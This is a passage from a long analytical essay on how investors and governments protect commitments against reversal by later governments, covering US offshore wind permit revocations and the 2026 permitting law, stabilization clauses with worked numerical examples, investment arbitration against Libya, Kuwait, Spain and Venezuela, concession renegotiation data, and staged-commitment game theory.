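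The administration also used a quieter method, called voluntary remand. Local opponents had sued to overturn several wind permits, and the government's lawyers, who were supposed to defend the permits, instead asked judges to return them to the Interior Department for reconsideration. Judges usually agree to such requests. They did so for SouthCoast Wind in 2025 and for Atlantic Shores in August 2026, and by October the government had made the same request for three more projects, as AP's *Trump again targets offshore wind* reports. One was again Revolution Wind, which by then had all 65 turbines in place and had been producing power since March, according to Gallucci (2026), *Trump goes after an offshore wind farm that's already up and running*.

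The developer of the Maryland project had expected this and asked a judge to forbid it in advance. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Asks Court to Remand Second Offshore Wind Approval* reports that she ruled the company had to wait until the department had acted. Meanwhile, officials had begun buying back other wind leases, which gave the departing companies at least some money.

### Why oil and gas firms wanted protection too

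Mining and pipeline companies lost approvals after elections before wind developers did. Barack Obama's administration revoked a permit for the Spruce No. 1 coal mine in West Virginia. Biden cancelled the border permit for the Keystone XL oil pipeline on his first day in office, and his administration later blocked the Twin Metals copper mine in Minnesota by cancelling its lease renewals. In 2024 it also paused decisions on new terminals for exporting natural gas.

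Oil and gas executives saw that a future Democratic president might copy Trump's methods. Mike Sommers, who runs the American Petroleum Institute, said that dealing with the freeze on renewable energy permits would help stop such a president from using the same tactic against pipelines and drilling sites. SEEC's *Trump Is the Biggest Wild Card in Permitting Reform* (2025), an article on the website of a group of House Democrats, reports his remark.

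Both sides could do better under a rule that protects permits of every kind, just as both parties could gain from restraint in the earlier model of two long-lived parties. But the side in power has to give up something now, and some of its members may not think the trade is worth it.

Oil and gas companies had one protection that wind companies lacked. In 1978, during an energy crisis, Congress required the government to compensate the holder of an offshore oil or gas lease if it cancelled the lease through no fault of the holder. The payment is the lesser of the cancelled rights' market value and the holder's spending plus interest. When Congress allowed offshore wind leasing in 2005, it did not extend the rule to wind leases. Breakthrough Journal contends that lenders take this difference into account when they set their terms.

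### The clause that the House removed

The first serious attempt to protect permits came in the SPEED Act, a House bill to shorten environmental reviews. Jared Golden, a Democrat from Maine, pushed for a clause that would stop any president from revoking an approved permit. The House Natural Resources Committee added it and approved the bill in November 2025 by 25 votes to 18, with only two Democrats in favour.

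Under the clause, an agency could revoke or suspend an authorization only if a court ordered it, the holder broke the permit's terms or the law, the holder obtained the permit by fraud, the holder asked for the change, or the agency had to prevent an immediate and serious harm that the original review had not considered. The agency would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil cases require. It also could not ask a court to throw out a permit unless the holder agreed.

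The law scholar Eric Biber, in Legal Planet's *Permit Certainty*, doubted that the ban would achieve much. It applied "except as provided in this subsection or existing law", and existing law already gives agencies many ways to revoke permits. Another sentence provided that the clause did not limit any existing authority, and Biber wondered what the clause did at all. An agency could also go looking for a violation. The administration was already accusing wind farms of breaking a law that protects migratory birds. A developer could fight the accusation in court, but would usually lose money during the case.

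Biber was fairly sympathetic to the people who had to write the clause. Companies could ignore the conditions of a permit that could never be revoked, but if any violation justified revocation, a hostile agency would find one. He also pointed out that the clause protected only companies that already had permits, not those whose applications the government was delaying.

Republicans Andy Harris, Chris Smith and Jeff Van Drew objected to the clause in a letter to Trump on 5 December 2025, saying it would leave his administration with fewer tools to halt offshore wind. They called the wind approvals errors that the executive should be free to revisit (Rep. Chris Smith's office, 2025). Harris then proposed amendments to delete the clause and to exclude offshore wind from the rest of the bill. Both changes went through and won over conservative holdouts.

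On 18 December the House passed the bill by 221 votes to 196. Eleven Democrats voted for it, including Golden, whose own clause had just been removed. The American Clean Power Association withdrew its support, according to NOTUS's *Trump's Energy Agenda Has Taken Over Congress' Permitting Reform Ambitions* (2025). Four days later the administration suspended the five wind farms, and the leading Senate Democrats broke off talks. They had little reason to negotiate faster permits for all projects while the president could decide afterwards which permits to honour.

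### Making revocation expensive

The next proposals focused more on money. The FREEDOM Act, which three Democrats and three Republicans sponsored in the House, set deadlines of between 90 days and two years for federal permits and fined an agency between $1,000 and $100,000 for each day it was late. An agency could revoke a permit for a fully approved project only if a court ordered the agency to do so, or if there was a clear and immediate harm that the agency could not fix while construction continued. The bill also banned voluntary remand without the developer's consent. If a court overturned a stop-work order, the agency would have to cover the developer's losses. IFP put the losses from the stop-work orders earlier in 2025 at $60 million for Revolution Wind and $50 million for Empire Wind.

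Breakthrough Journal proposed going further and sparing companies the need to sue, since a developer with several projects before the same department may be afraid to take it to court over one of them. Under the proposal, the government would start paying a permit holder as soon as it suspended the permit, whatever its reasons, and could recover the money only by proving that the holder had seriously broken the permit's terms.

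Congress eventually enacted a form of permit certainty through a bill other than the SPEED Act or the FREEDOM Act. On 30 September 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators released the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it in November by 62 votes to 33, with 14 Democrats in favour, and the House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176. Trump signed it two days later (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

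The September text barred agencies from revoking, suspending or altering any federal authorization in effect on or after 16 September 2026, with exceptions much like those in Golden's clause. An agency that claimed an urgent danger would need new information, which would make it harder to revive an old concern about radar, and would have to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. If it failed, the developer would get its permit back, and a court could award legal fees, the costs of delay, and an additional 25 to 50 percent of what the developer had spent on the project so far.

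If the owners of Revolution Wind, a $6.2 billion project, had spent the whole sum when an agency unlawfully interfered, the extra award alone would come to between $1.55 billion and $3.1 billion. The judge would set the percentage based partly on bad faith and on whether the government had treated similar projects the same way, so the government could owe more for its fifth unlawful order against an industry than for its first.

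The schemes differ in when the government pays, how much it pays, and whose budget the money comes from.

| Scheme | What triggers payment | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 rule for offshore oil and gas leases | The government cancels a lease without fault by the holder | The lesser of market value and spending plus interest | The federal government |
| Breakthrough Journal's proposal | Any suspension of a permit, at once | Much the same as the 1978 rule | The federal government |
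| FREEDOM Act | A court overturns a stop-work order or revocation | The developer's losses | The agency's own budget |
| BAAJA, September text | The agency fails to justify its action in court | Legal and delay costs, plus 25 to 50 percent of spending so far | The Judgment Fund |

The Judgment Fund is a standing Treasury account that pays court awards against the government. A developer can count on it because Congress does not have to appropriate money for each award. But officials who issue an unlawful order lose nothing from their own programmes, which is why IFP preferred to charge the agency. BAAJA's awards are far larger than the FREEDOM Act's damages, so they may still deter a president who cares about the total bill, but a department head might hardly notice them.

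BAAJA also addressed the applicants that Golden's clause had left out. National Law Review's *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) describes a separate remedy for applicants who lose a permit or wait too long for one because the government has deliberately treated a whole category of projects worse than others. A court could award them 50 to 100 percent of the expected construction cost if they proved the pattern and showed that they could have built the project. If they later received their permits, they would have to finish the project or return the money.

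The date of signing mattered to the wind farms. A special rule sent any new interference with a project back to the judge who had blocked an earlier stop-work order, but only if that stop-work order came within a year before the law took effect. Trump signed the law nineteen days before the order of 22 December 2025 would have been too old to qualify. It is less clear how the law applies to the October requests to reopen permits. The law protects approvals that were in effect in mid-September, but it also lets an agency act under a court order, which includes a remand. Much could depend on whether judges let the government rely on an order it requested.

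### What is left for voters to decide?

The objection to all such devices is that elections are supposed to change things. Thomas Jefferson made a strong version of it in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that no law should last longer. Few people now want every statute to expire on schedule, but his concern is reasonable. Someone who first votes in 2028 had no say in promises made in 2026, and voters may since have removed the officials who made them.

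Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the outgoing Congress passed BAAJA before they took their seats. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that Democratic opponents wanted to wait and negotiate from a stronger position in January. Some also disliked that future presidents would be unable to revoke permits from earlier ones, which would leave their party stuck with pipelines it had campaigned against.

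The usual reply, which follows *Winstar*, is that compensation leaves voters free to change policy as long as they pay for the losses they cause. Suppose a government has promised a pipeline's owner 45 if it closes the pipeline early. A successor that thinks closure is worth 60 to the public can close it, pay the 45, and still gain. If it thinks closure is worth only 30, it will leave the pipeline open, which seems right, because closure would destroy more value than it created. Without the promise, the successor might close the pipeline in either case, since the owner would bear the loss.

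I find this reply too quick to settle the matter.

The government that makes the promise also sets the compensation for breaking it, and may have good reason to set it high. If the promised sum were 200 instead of 45, the successor would keep the pipeline even though closing it was worth more than the owner's loss. Voters would still be legally free to change the policy, but the compensation could make the change unaffordable. The amount is easier to defend when it is based on what the firm spent or lost. The 1978 rule for oil and gas leases does this by paying the lesser of two measures, whereas BAAJA's extra 25 to 50 percent exceeds the cost of delay and is partly a penalty.

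Full compensation can also make firms careless. In 1984 the economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed that landowners who expect full payment if the state takes their land will build too much on it, because they ignore the chance that the buildings will be lost. A company that knows a coal plant may soon look like a mistake should probably hesitate to build it, and guaranteed compensation gives it less reason to hesitate.

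American voters have a further safeguard because BAAJA binds agencies and presidents but not Congress. Opponents have already promised to work with the new members to undo the law, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026). Repeal will be hard because Trump can veto it until January 2029, and after that it would normally need 60 votes in a Senate where 14 Democrats voted for the law. Until it is repealed, a Democratic president who wants to cancel a pipeline permit that Trump granted will face the same burden of proof, and possibly the same financial cost, as Trump would for stopping a wind farm.

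## What do protective contract clauses do, and have they held?

A firm that distrusts the next legislature can negotiate a stabilization clause, a contract term that shields an investor from later changes in law. In older clauses, governments promised that new laws would not apply to the investor, but in newer ones they mostly promise to compensate the investor if the laws do apply. The thrifts in *Winstar* enforced a promise of this newer kind.

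Governments offer such clauses because investors demand higher returns without them. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, a World Bank study of Latin America, Guasch (2004) reports that regulatory risk adds 2 to 6 percentage points to the cost of capital. An increase of 5 points can reduce what a bidder will pay for a public utility by 35 percent, or raise customers' bills by 20 percent.

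### One new tax, five clauses

Suppose a project earns 20 a year and has ten years left to run. A new government takes office and imposes a tax that costs the project 8 a year. That comes to 80 over ten years, but at a discount rate of 10 percent the firm's loss today is

8 × (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰) / 0.1 = 49.2.

The project was worth 122.9 to the firm the day before the tax, and it is worth 73.7 the day after.

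Under a freezing clause, a firm stays subject to the law in force when it signed its contract with the government. If the government later raises a tax, the firm keeps paying the old rate while others pay the new one. But this depends on the tax office respecting the exemption. If officials collect the higher tax anyway, or withhold an export licence until the firm pays, the firm has only a claim for breach of contract.

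Under an economic-equilibrium clause, the firm pays the tax like any other company, and the two sides then adjust the rest of the contract until the firm is as well off as before. The government might lower a royalty by 8 a year or let the firm raise its prices. It may prefer to lengthen the contract, because that costs it nothing until long after its ministers have left office. In this example, no extension would fully compensate the firm. The project earns 12 a year after tax, and ten more years, starting in year eleven, are worth only 28.4 today. Even a permanent extension would add just 46.3, less than the firm has lost.

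A change-in-law clause requires the government to reimburse a firm for the costs of a new law, often only those above a threshold. If the firm bears the first 2 a year, the government pays the other 6, which is worth 36.9 today. How much the firm recovers depends on which laws qualify. Many contracts exclude general taxes, so the firm might recover most of its loss if a tax fell only on its own industry, but nothing if it fell on every company.

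A termination payment falls due when the contract ends early. A tax would not normally end a contract, but some contracts let the firm leave and claim payment if the government badly damages the project. The firm then gives up a project now worth 73.7 to it. If the payment equals the full value of the income the firm expected before the tax, it receives 122.9 and loses nothing. If the payment covers only its unrecovered investment, say 90, the firm recovers 16.3 of its loss. If the payment covered only a bank debt of 60, the firm would have no reason to leave.

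An arbitration clause moves a dispute out of the host country's courts, where the new government may appoint the judges, to private arbitrators who often sit in another country. The clause provides no money by itself, but under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries will enforce the arbitrators' award, so a winner can try to seize the government's commercial property abroad. If the firm has a 70 percent chance of winning 49.2 after five years, without interest, and spends 5 on lawyers at the start, its claim is worth about 16.4 today. Interest at 10 percent would raise that to 29.4.

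| Protection | What happens | Share of the 49.2 loss made good |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing clause | The firm is exempt from the tax | 49.2 |
| Economic-equilibrium clause | The government cuts a royalty by 8 a year | 49.2 |
| Economic-equilibrium clause | The government extends the contract by ten years | 28.4 |
| Change-in-law payment | The government pays 6 of the 8 a year | 36.9 |
| Termination payment | The government pays the full value of lost income | 49.2 |
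| Termination payment | The government pays unrecovered investment of 90 | 16.3 |
| Arbitration abroad | The firm has a 70 percent chance of an award in five years, without interest | 16.4 |

Every row but the last applies only if the government does what the contract requires. If it refuses, the firm has to ask the arbitrators to enforce its freezing clause or termination formula, and it can expect a result closer to 16 than to 49.

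### Libya, Kuwait and a province of Argentina

Between 1955 and 1968 the Kingdom of Libya granted oil concessions to Texaco and a partner company. The contracts had a freezing clause that barred Libya from altering the companies' rights without their consent. In 1969 army officers led by Muammar Gaddafi overthrew the king, and in 1973 and 1974 the new regime nationalized the concessions.

Libya boycotted the arbitration that followed. In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), the sole arbitrator, the French law professor René-Jean Dupuy, ruled that a sovereign state can bind itself by contract, that the revolution had not released Libya from its promise, and that Libya must give the companies their concessions back. But Libya kept the oilfields, and later that year it settled with the companies for $152 million worth of crude oil. Arbitrators in two similar Libyan cases declined to order the return of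 the concessions.

Five years later, the tribunal in *Kuwait v. Aminoil* (1982) read a freezing clause more narrowly. Kuwait's ruler had granted the American company Aminoil a 60-year concession in 1948 and promised not to annul it by legislation. Kuwait nationalized the company's operations in 1977. The majority held that a state could give up its right to nationalize only expressly and for a fairly limited time, which a general promise covering 60 years did not do. Aminoil still received about $180 million, including interest. Neither company got its oilfield back, and in both cases the clause served mainly as a basis for bargaining over money.

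Compensation can take many years to arrive. In 1995 a new government took office in the Argentine province of Tucumán and tried to limit water-price increases that its predecessor had agreed to. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2005) reports that the operator gave up the concession in 1996. Its French parent company, later called Vivendi, took the dispute to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration body. The company lost its main claims in 2000, had part of that decision annulled in 2002, and won $105 million in 2007. Argentina settled in 2013, eighteen years after the change of government, and paid in bonds at a discount.

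Delay also weakens the deterrent. The government described earlier, with a 60 percent chance of surviving each period, would treat a bill for 50 due five periods later as a cost of about 2.3 today. Even a clause that is eventually enforced in full may therefore do little to restrain the government that breaks the contract, because a later government will have to pay.

### Spain's solar and wind tariffs

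Most of the investors who built Spain's solar and wind plants relied on a 2007 decree that set generous payments for their electricity, rather than on individual contracts with the state. The Energy Charter Treaty also covered foreign investors. Its members promise to treat one another's energy investors fairly and to accept arbitration. Spain then cut the payments in stages.

The change of government only partly explains this. According to Libertad Digital's *Así crece la deuda por los impagos de Sánchez a las renovables* (2026), the changes ran from 2010 to 2014 under two prime ministers, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero and Mariano Rajoy. Zapatero's government, which had issued the 2007 decree, began the cuts when the financial crisis depleted public funds. Rajoy took office in late 2011 and replaced the whole system in 2013.

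Foreign investors began more than 50 arbitrations. By April 2026 they had won 27 awards worth €1,748.5 million, and three cases were undecided, according to Libertad Digital's *Tres casos de las renovables siguen pendientes de sentencia* (2026). The newspaper, a critic of the present government, puts the total at about €2.3 billion with interest and legal costs.

Some awards have been annulled. The investment fund Eiser won €128 million in 2017 over three solar plants, but in 2020 an ICSID committee annulled the award because one arbitrator had not disclosed his close professional relationship with the claimants' expert. Eiser brought its claim again and won €262 million in October 2025. El Español's *España se 'atrinchera' en su batalla por las renovables* (2026) attributes the increase partly to lower interest rates, which make lost future income worth more today. The tribunal assumed that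 the plants would last 25 years, not the 40 that Eiser claimed. Spain has asked to have this award annulled too, which suspends payment again.

Spain has also persuaded some tribunals and courts that arbitrators have no authority over disputes between an EU country and investors from elsewhere in the EU. Swedish courts annulled three awards, and in October 2024 two ICSID tribunals dismissed claims totalling €72 million from a Belgian and a Danish investor (Economía Digital's *España gana dos arbitrajes a inversores que reclamaban 72 millones*).

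Spain has paid very little of the money awarded. El Día's *Los fondos buitre rompen el cerrojo* (2025) reports that Spain made its first payment in 2025, paying €32 million on a €23.5 million award to the Japanese company JGC. That equals less than 2 percent of the principal in the 27 awards. JGC had already sold its claim to Blasket, a fund that buys unpaid awards and tries to collect them. A company that sells its claim gets cash sooner but leaves part of the eventual payment to the buyer.

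The European Commission regards payment to EU investors as illegal state aid, so Spain has a legal as well as a financial reason to refuse. Creditors have therefore looked for Spanish property abroad. In Belgium, the creditor Blasket froze €75.76 million belonging to Enaire, Spain's state air-navigation company, to collect on a 2019 award. A Belgian court lifted the freeze in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Sąd w Belgii uchylił zamrożenie aktywów Hiszpanii o wartości 75,76 mln euro*.

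American courts have been more helpful to the investors. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal, which left the lower court's decision in place. Romania Insider's *Washington Verdict* presents this as a ruling that EU law is no defence, but the Supreme Court did not rule on that question. In November investors were still asking a federal appeals court to uphold enforcement of their awards (Hanson 2026, *Renewables Investors Defend $400M Of Awards Against Spain*).

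Pedro Sánchez's government, which is now resisting payment, took office in 2018, after the last of the cuts. It inherited the bill for decisions it did not make, so it has much the same reason to refuse to pay as a new government has to refuse to honor a contract its predecessor signed.

### Venezuela and the oil companies

Venezuela nationalized its oil industry in the 1970s, including the operations of Exxon and other American companies. In the 1990s it invited foreign companies back to develop the heavy crude of the Orinoco Belt. Mobil, which later merged with Exxon, joined the Cerro Negro project there in 1997. Mobil's contract required the state oil company, PDVSA, to compensate it if the government discriminated against the project, but limited the compensation when oil prices were high. High prices also make an oilfield more attractive to seize, so the protection was weakest when Mobil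 was most likely to need it.

Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in 1999, and from 2004 he forced oil companies to renegotiate their contracts. In 2007 he demanded majority control of the Orinoco projects for PDVSA, the state oil company. Chevron accepted the new terms and stayed, while ExxonMobil refused, lost its assets there and went to arbitration.

Exxon won two arbitrations against Venezuela and its state oil company, PDVSA, but collected only part of the money. In a case under the contract, arbitrators at the International Chamber of Commerce awarded Exxon $908 million from PDVSA at the end of 2011. PDVSA said it would pay $255 million in cash, after subtracting money frozen in New York and debts linked to the project. Exxon also sued Venezuela under an investment treaty, seeking up to $10 billion. An ICSID tribunal awarded it about $1.6 billion in 2014, but an annulment committee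 threw out most of that in 2017, partly because of how the tribunal had treated the contract's limit on compensation. The two cases overlapped, and Exxon could not keep the full amount from both.

A new ICSID award in 2023 was for about $985.5 million plus interest and costs. In September 2025, a US court ordered Venezuela to pay, according to NPR's *Oil giant ExxonMobil left Venezuela years ago. Now it's considering a return* (2026), and an appeals court upheld the order in April 2026. Orinoco Tribune's *ExxonMobil Eyes Return to Venezuela Under Post-US-Bombing Hydrocarbons Framework*, an account sympathetic to the Chávez movement, describes the award as still unpaid in November.

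In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Donald Trump called oil executives to the White House to urge them to invest there. Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, told Trump that the country was "uninvestable" in its present condition and would need durable protections for investors and a new hydrocarbons law. Exxon had already lost its assets there twice, and Woods said a third entry would require significant changes (Crowley, in *ExxonMobil signs deal with Venezuela in step toward re-entering the country*).

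Within weeks, on 29 January, Venezuela's National Assembly changed the law to give private companies more control over the projects they share with PDVSA, cap royalties at 30 percent, and set a new tax of up to 15 percent of gross revenue. Press reports said that companies could also take disputes to independent arbitrators. Delcy Rodríguez, the acting president who promoted the law, had been Maduro's vice-president. Their political movement had seized oilfields in 2007 and was now offering them on better terms. A later government could change the law again just as quickly.

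Chevron moved first, announcing in September that it planned to invest more than $7 billion over five years and roughly double its Venezuelan output, to about 600,000 barrels a day (The Rio Times' *Exxon Signs Preliminary Venezuela Oil Pact*). Smaller American companies have won drilling rights. On 9 November Exxon signed a memorandum with PDVSA to study possible projects. The memorandum does not commit Exxon to any spending, so the company can proceed in small steps. According to Orinoco Tribune, it does not mention the unpaid award.

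Nobody could have known in 2007 that Chevron would gain an advantage by accepting worse terms in Venezuela instead of relying on its legal rights. American sanctions tied up the company's assets there for years, and its advantage today owes a good deal to a military operation that nobody drafting a contract could have foreseen.

### How often contracts are reopened

Famous cases are a poor guide to how contracts usually fare. Guasch collected data on more than 1,000 infrastructure concessions that Latin American and Caribbean governments granted between 1985 and 2000. A concession gives a company the right to run a service, such as a toll road or a water system, for a fixed number of years. Guasch counted a contract as renegotiated only if the two sides changed it significantly in a way its terms had not provided for, which excluded scheduled price reviews.

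Thirty percent of the concessions were renegotiated. The rate was 9.7 percent in electricity, 54.7 percent in transport and 74.4 percent in water and sanitation. On average, this happened 2.2 years into contracts typically meant to last 15 to 30 years. Undated slides from the International Transport Forum give higher rates for a different set of Latin American projects, including 87 percent in water and 41 percent in electricity.

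Companies asked for the change in 61 percent of cases and governments in 26 percent, and the rest were joint requests, so governments were not breaking their word three times out of four. The results tended to favour the companies. Prices rose in 62 percent of renegotiations and fell in 19 percent, and companies got more time to make promised investments in 69 percent. Some had probably bid too low in order to win, expecting to improve the terms afterwards. Renegotiation was much rarer where a regulator existed, at 17 percent compared with 61 percent where there was none, though countries that set up regulators may differ in other ways too.

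Guasch and colleagues examine government-initiated renegotiations in a sample of 307 water and transport concessions in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. Of these concessions, 162 were renegotiated. Governments alone initiated 94 of the renegotiations, 79 percent of them after one national election had taken place during the contract. Renegotiations initiated by companies were spread fairly evenly among contracts with no elections, one or two.

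That pattern fits the idea that new governments reopen old bargains, but an election does not always change the government. Guasch and colleagues explain that they could not measure political turnover well because Mexico's ruling party stayed in power through an election in the middle of the period, though a rival faction may have taken control of the party, and because many water systems belong to cities, where the relevant vote is local. Governments also stepped in to rescue toll roads that had far fewer drivers than forecast, and some of those changes helped the company.

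The same data allow a rough test of two protective clauses. Governments were less likely to start a renegotiation when the contract included a formal arbitration process, and more likely to when it guaranteed the company a minimum income. This may be because an income guarantee leaves the government with a large bill when traffic is lower than expected, which gives it a reason to reopen the contract. By 2004, Colombia owed its road companies about $100 million under such guarantees.

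*Renegotiations of Water Concessions*, a smaller study of 31 Portuguese concessions between 1995 and 2015, also finds that elections tend to increase renegotiation, though only indirectly.

### Car parks and contested elections

If firms and officials fear the next government, they may write stricter contracts where an election could easily change who governs. Beuve, Moszoro and Saussier (2019), in *Political Contestability and Public Contract Rigidity*, tested this on French car parks. Car parks suit the test because running one for a town is much like running one for a shopping centre. The study covers 279 contracts signed by a single company, 233 with public authorities and 46 with private firms such as clinics and airports.

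The researchers used a computer to count words associated with seven kinds of strict term, including penalties, arbitration, termination and litigation. They converted each count into standard deviations from the average and added the seven scores. Public contracts scored 10.8 points higher than private ones, an average of about 1.5 standard deviations per category, after adjusting for contract length and type, car park size and several other differences.

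The evidence on political competition is more mixed. Public contracts were stricter in towns where votes were spread across more parties. Their total score rose by about 3.2 points for each additional party of effective size, or just under half a standard deviation per category. Beuve and colleagues also report that public contracts were stricter where the last mayoral race was close, but their estimates do not quite support that. Where the margin was under 10 percent, private contracts scored 15.8 points lower than elsewhere, while public contracts gained 15.7 points relative to private ones. Public contracts in those towns were therefore about as strict as public contracts elsewhere.

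A change in the law gives stronger evidence. In 1993, after a series of corruption scandals, France required towns to hold open competitions for contracts like these. Among 94 contracts from 29 towns that had signed at least one before the law and one after, strictness rose by roughly two standard deviations more per category in towns where politics was consistently closely contested than in the others.

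The car-park study measures the wording of contracts on the day they are signed, so it cannot show whether strict contracts survive a new mayor. It also does not identify who wanted the strict terms. The company may have feared the next mayor, or the mayor may have feared that opponents would accuse him of handing out favours. Beuve and colleagues say these motives are hard to separate, but the effect of an anti-corruption law fits the second explanation somewhat better.

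Strict wording does not keep a contract unchanged either. *Contractual Rigidity and Political Contestability* (Beuve, Moszoro and Spiller, 2021) finds that public contracts are renegotiated more often than comparable private ones, particularly where politics is contested. It suggests that rigid contracts need formal amendments for adjustments that private firms would settle informally. Frequent renegotiation can therefore mean that the two sides are adjusting a contract to keep it in force.

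### Do the clauses deter good laws?

Lawyers call it regulatory chill when the cost of compensation stops a government from passing a law its citizens need. In 2003 Amnesty International raised the problem over the Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan pipeline, which a BP-led consortium was building from Azerbaijan to the Turkish coast. Turkey had agreed to compensate the companies if later laws upset the project's economic equilibrium. Amnesty argued that Turkey might have to compensate them for measures that improved safety or protected people living along the route, and might therefore decide not to act.

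A 2008 study by the lawyer Andrea Shemberg for the World Bank's private-sector arm and the United Nations compared nearly 90 contracts and model contracts. It found that those from developing countries gave investors much broader protection against new social and environmental laws than those from rich countries. That may reflect developing countries' weaker bargaining power, but investors also have more reason to want protection where courts are unreliable.

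Laws lost this way are hard to count, because proposals that officials quietly drop leave little trace. Tobacco offers an unusually visible example, though it involved an investment treaty and not a contract clause. In 2011 Philip Morris began arbitration against Australia over the country's law requiring plain cigarette packets. New Zealand, which was planning a similar law, said in 2013 that it might wait for the legal challenges to finish. It did wait, and its parliament passed the law in 2016, after the tribunal dismissed the case in December 2015.

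Lawyers have responded by drafting narrower clauses. In September 2003 the pipeline companies signed a binding undertaking not to use their agreements against human rights, health, safety or environmental laws that met international standards. In 2011 John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights, recommended a similar limit for all investment contracts, but only where the new law did not discriminate against the investor.

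Britain's standard contracts for privately financed hospitals and schools split the cost of new laws between the government and the company according to the type of law. The government paid for laws that singled out the project or its industry, such as a rule aimed only at privately run hospitals. The company bore most of the cost of general laws, such as a fire-safety rule for every building in the country, although the two sides could share the cost of building work that such a law required.

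The narrower clause leaves an incoming government free to regulate and still protects a firm that the government singles out. But it can be difficult to tell a general law from one that targets a single firm. If a country has only one copper mine, a new government can tax all copper exports, take 8 a year from the company that owns it, and argue that the clause does not apply because the tax is a general law.

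## When do staged, reversible or conditional steps help?

In a staged commitment, each side takes a step only after the other has done its part in the last one. A firm might build one furnace before ordering the next, or pay a tenth of the price and wait to see what it gets in return. It then has less to lose when a new government arrives, whereas contract clauses leave it arguing about money after that government has acted.

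The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, reprinted in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*) why splitting a promise into small steps can make it believable. In his example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep his million, and since both know this, neither will go first. If they instead take turns giving $1,000 at a time, neither has more than $1,000 at risk, and each can stop as soon as the other does.

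Small steps also let the two sides learn about each other. Schelling suggested that people with a large issue to settle might look for minor ones to negotiate first, for "practice". Some of this learning is lost when the government changes, because the people who negotiated for it have left office. Their successors can look up who paid what and when, but they may not be as confident as the people who were there.

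Staging works only if each side can tell whether the other has done what it promised. Schelling mentions a country that promises to stimulate exports "as much as possible", which nobody could check. A promise to raise exports by a particular amount would be better, even though exports can rise for reasons unrelated to the government's efforts.

### A road in ten payments

Suppose a mining company agrees to pay a regional government 100 to build a road that only the mine will use. If the company pays it all upfront, the government can keep the 100 and build nothing. The company therefore offers ten payments of 10, one for each stage of the road, and will leave for good if the government ever keeps a payment without building that stage. As soon as each stage begins, the government also receives 3 in taxes from the company's own work.

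A government that pockets a payment gains 10, but it loses 3 for every later stage that now never begins.

| Stage at which the government stops building | Gain from keeping the payment | Taxes lost from later stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 27 |
| 4 | 10 | 18 |
| 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Up to stage six, the government does better by building than by keeping the company's payment. At stage seven, it would gain 10 by keeping the payment and lose only 9 in later taxes, so it would not build. The company can foresee this and will not make the seventh payment. Stage six then becomes the last stage, and the government would keep that payment too because it has no later taxes to lose. The same reasoning applies to stage five, stage four and so on back to the start, so the company pays nothing and the government never builds the road.

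Real people are less selfish than this reasoning assumes, or less able to calculate ahead. In 1992 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published experiments with a similar game, in which two players pass a growing pot of money back and forth until one ends the game by taking the larger share. Few players took the money at the first opportunity, but most games ended before the last opportunity. A staged bargain with a known end may therefore survive for a while, though a company would be unwise to leave its largest payment until late.

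The simplest remedy is to have no fixed end. Suppose that after each stretch of road there is a probability q that the company will want another. The taxes that the government can expect from later stages are then

3q/(1 − q),

which reaches 10 when q is about 77 percent. This is the condition for a self-enforcing agreement again, with q in place of the weight on the future. If q is 90 percent, later stages are worth 27 and the government keeps building.

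An election can still make this arrangement fail. Suppose the opposition has promised to cancel the road, and the government cares only about taxes it will collect itself. If the government has an even chance of winning, and no later election matters, future taxes are worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 30, or 13.5, to it, and it still does better by building. If its chance of winning is only 30 percent, they are worth 8.1, and it does better by keeping the last payment before the vote without building.

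When a project has to end, the company can make the final payments smaller. The government would gain by stealing even a tiny last payment if it faced no penalty, but suppose cheating causes embarrassment equivalent to a loss of 1. The last of the ten payments can then be as large as 1, the ninth 4, the eighth 7 and the seventh 10. If the company pays 13 in each of the first six stages, the payments total 100 and the government never gains by cheating.

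The company could instead offer a benefit that continues only while the deal holds, such as a toll paid for as long as the road stays open. If the tolls are worth 12 to the government when the road is finished, it would lose that 12 by keeping the tenth payment of 10 without finishing the road, so the unravelling never begins. The company also has a reason to keep paying, since it needs the road.

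### Why investment starts low and grows

Companies that invest in a country year after year face a version of this problem with no last stage. Thomas and Worrall (1994), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, study a government that can seize what a foreign company produces, but knows that the company will then never invest there again. They find that investment starts below the efficient level, at which one more dollar invested would bring in just one more dollar. It then rises and, under some conditions, eventually reaches that level.

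In a working-paper version, Thomas and Worrall (1990) explain that the increase comes from postponing the government's share of the profits. Suppose the government expects 10 a year indefinitely and values a payment next year at 0.9 of the same payment today. The deal is then worth 100 to it, including this year's payment, so it will not seize the company's output as long as that output is worth no more than 100.

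If the company skips this year's payment and adds 11.1 to next year's to make up for it, the deal is still worth 100 today. But it will be worth 111.1 a year from now, because the larger payment will then be due. If the company also postpones the second year's payments, the deal will be worth 123.5 by the third year. The company can therefore risk more output each year without giving the government anything extra in today's money. The process stops when investment reaches the efficient level or when the government is due to receive all the expected profits.

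As the payments shift towards the government, the company's expected future returns fall. This resembles Vernon's obsolescing bargain, but in Thomas and Worrall's model the host does not have to gain leverage, because the company agrees to the declining returns at the start. A tax holiday for new investors would fit this plan.

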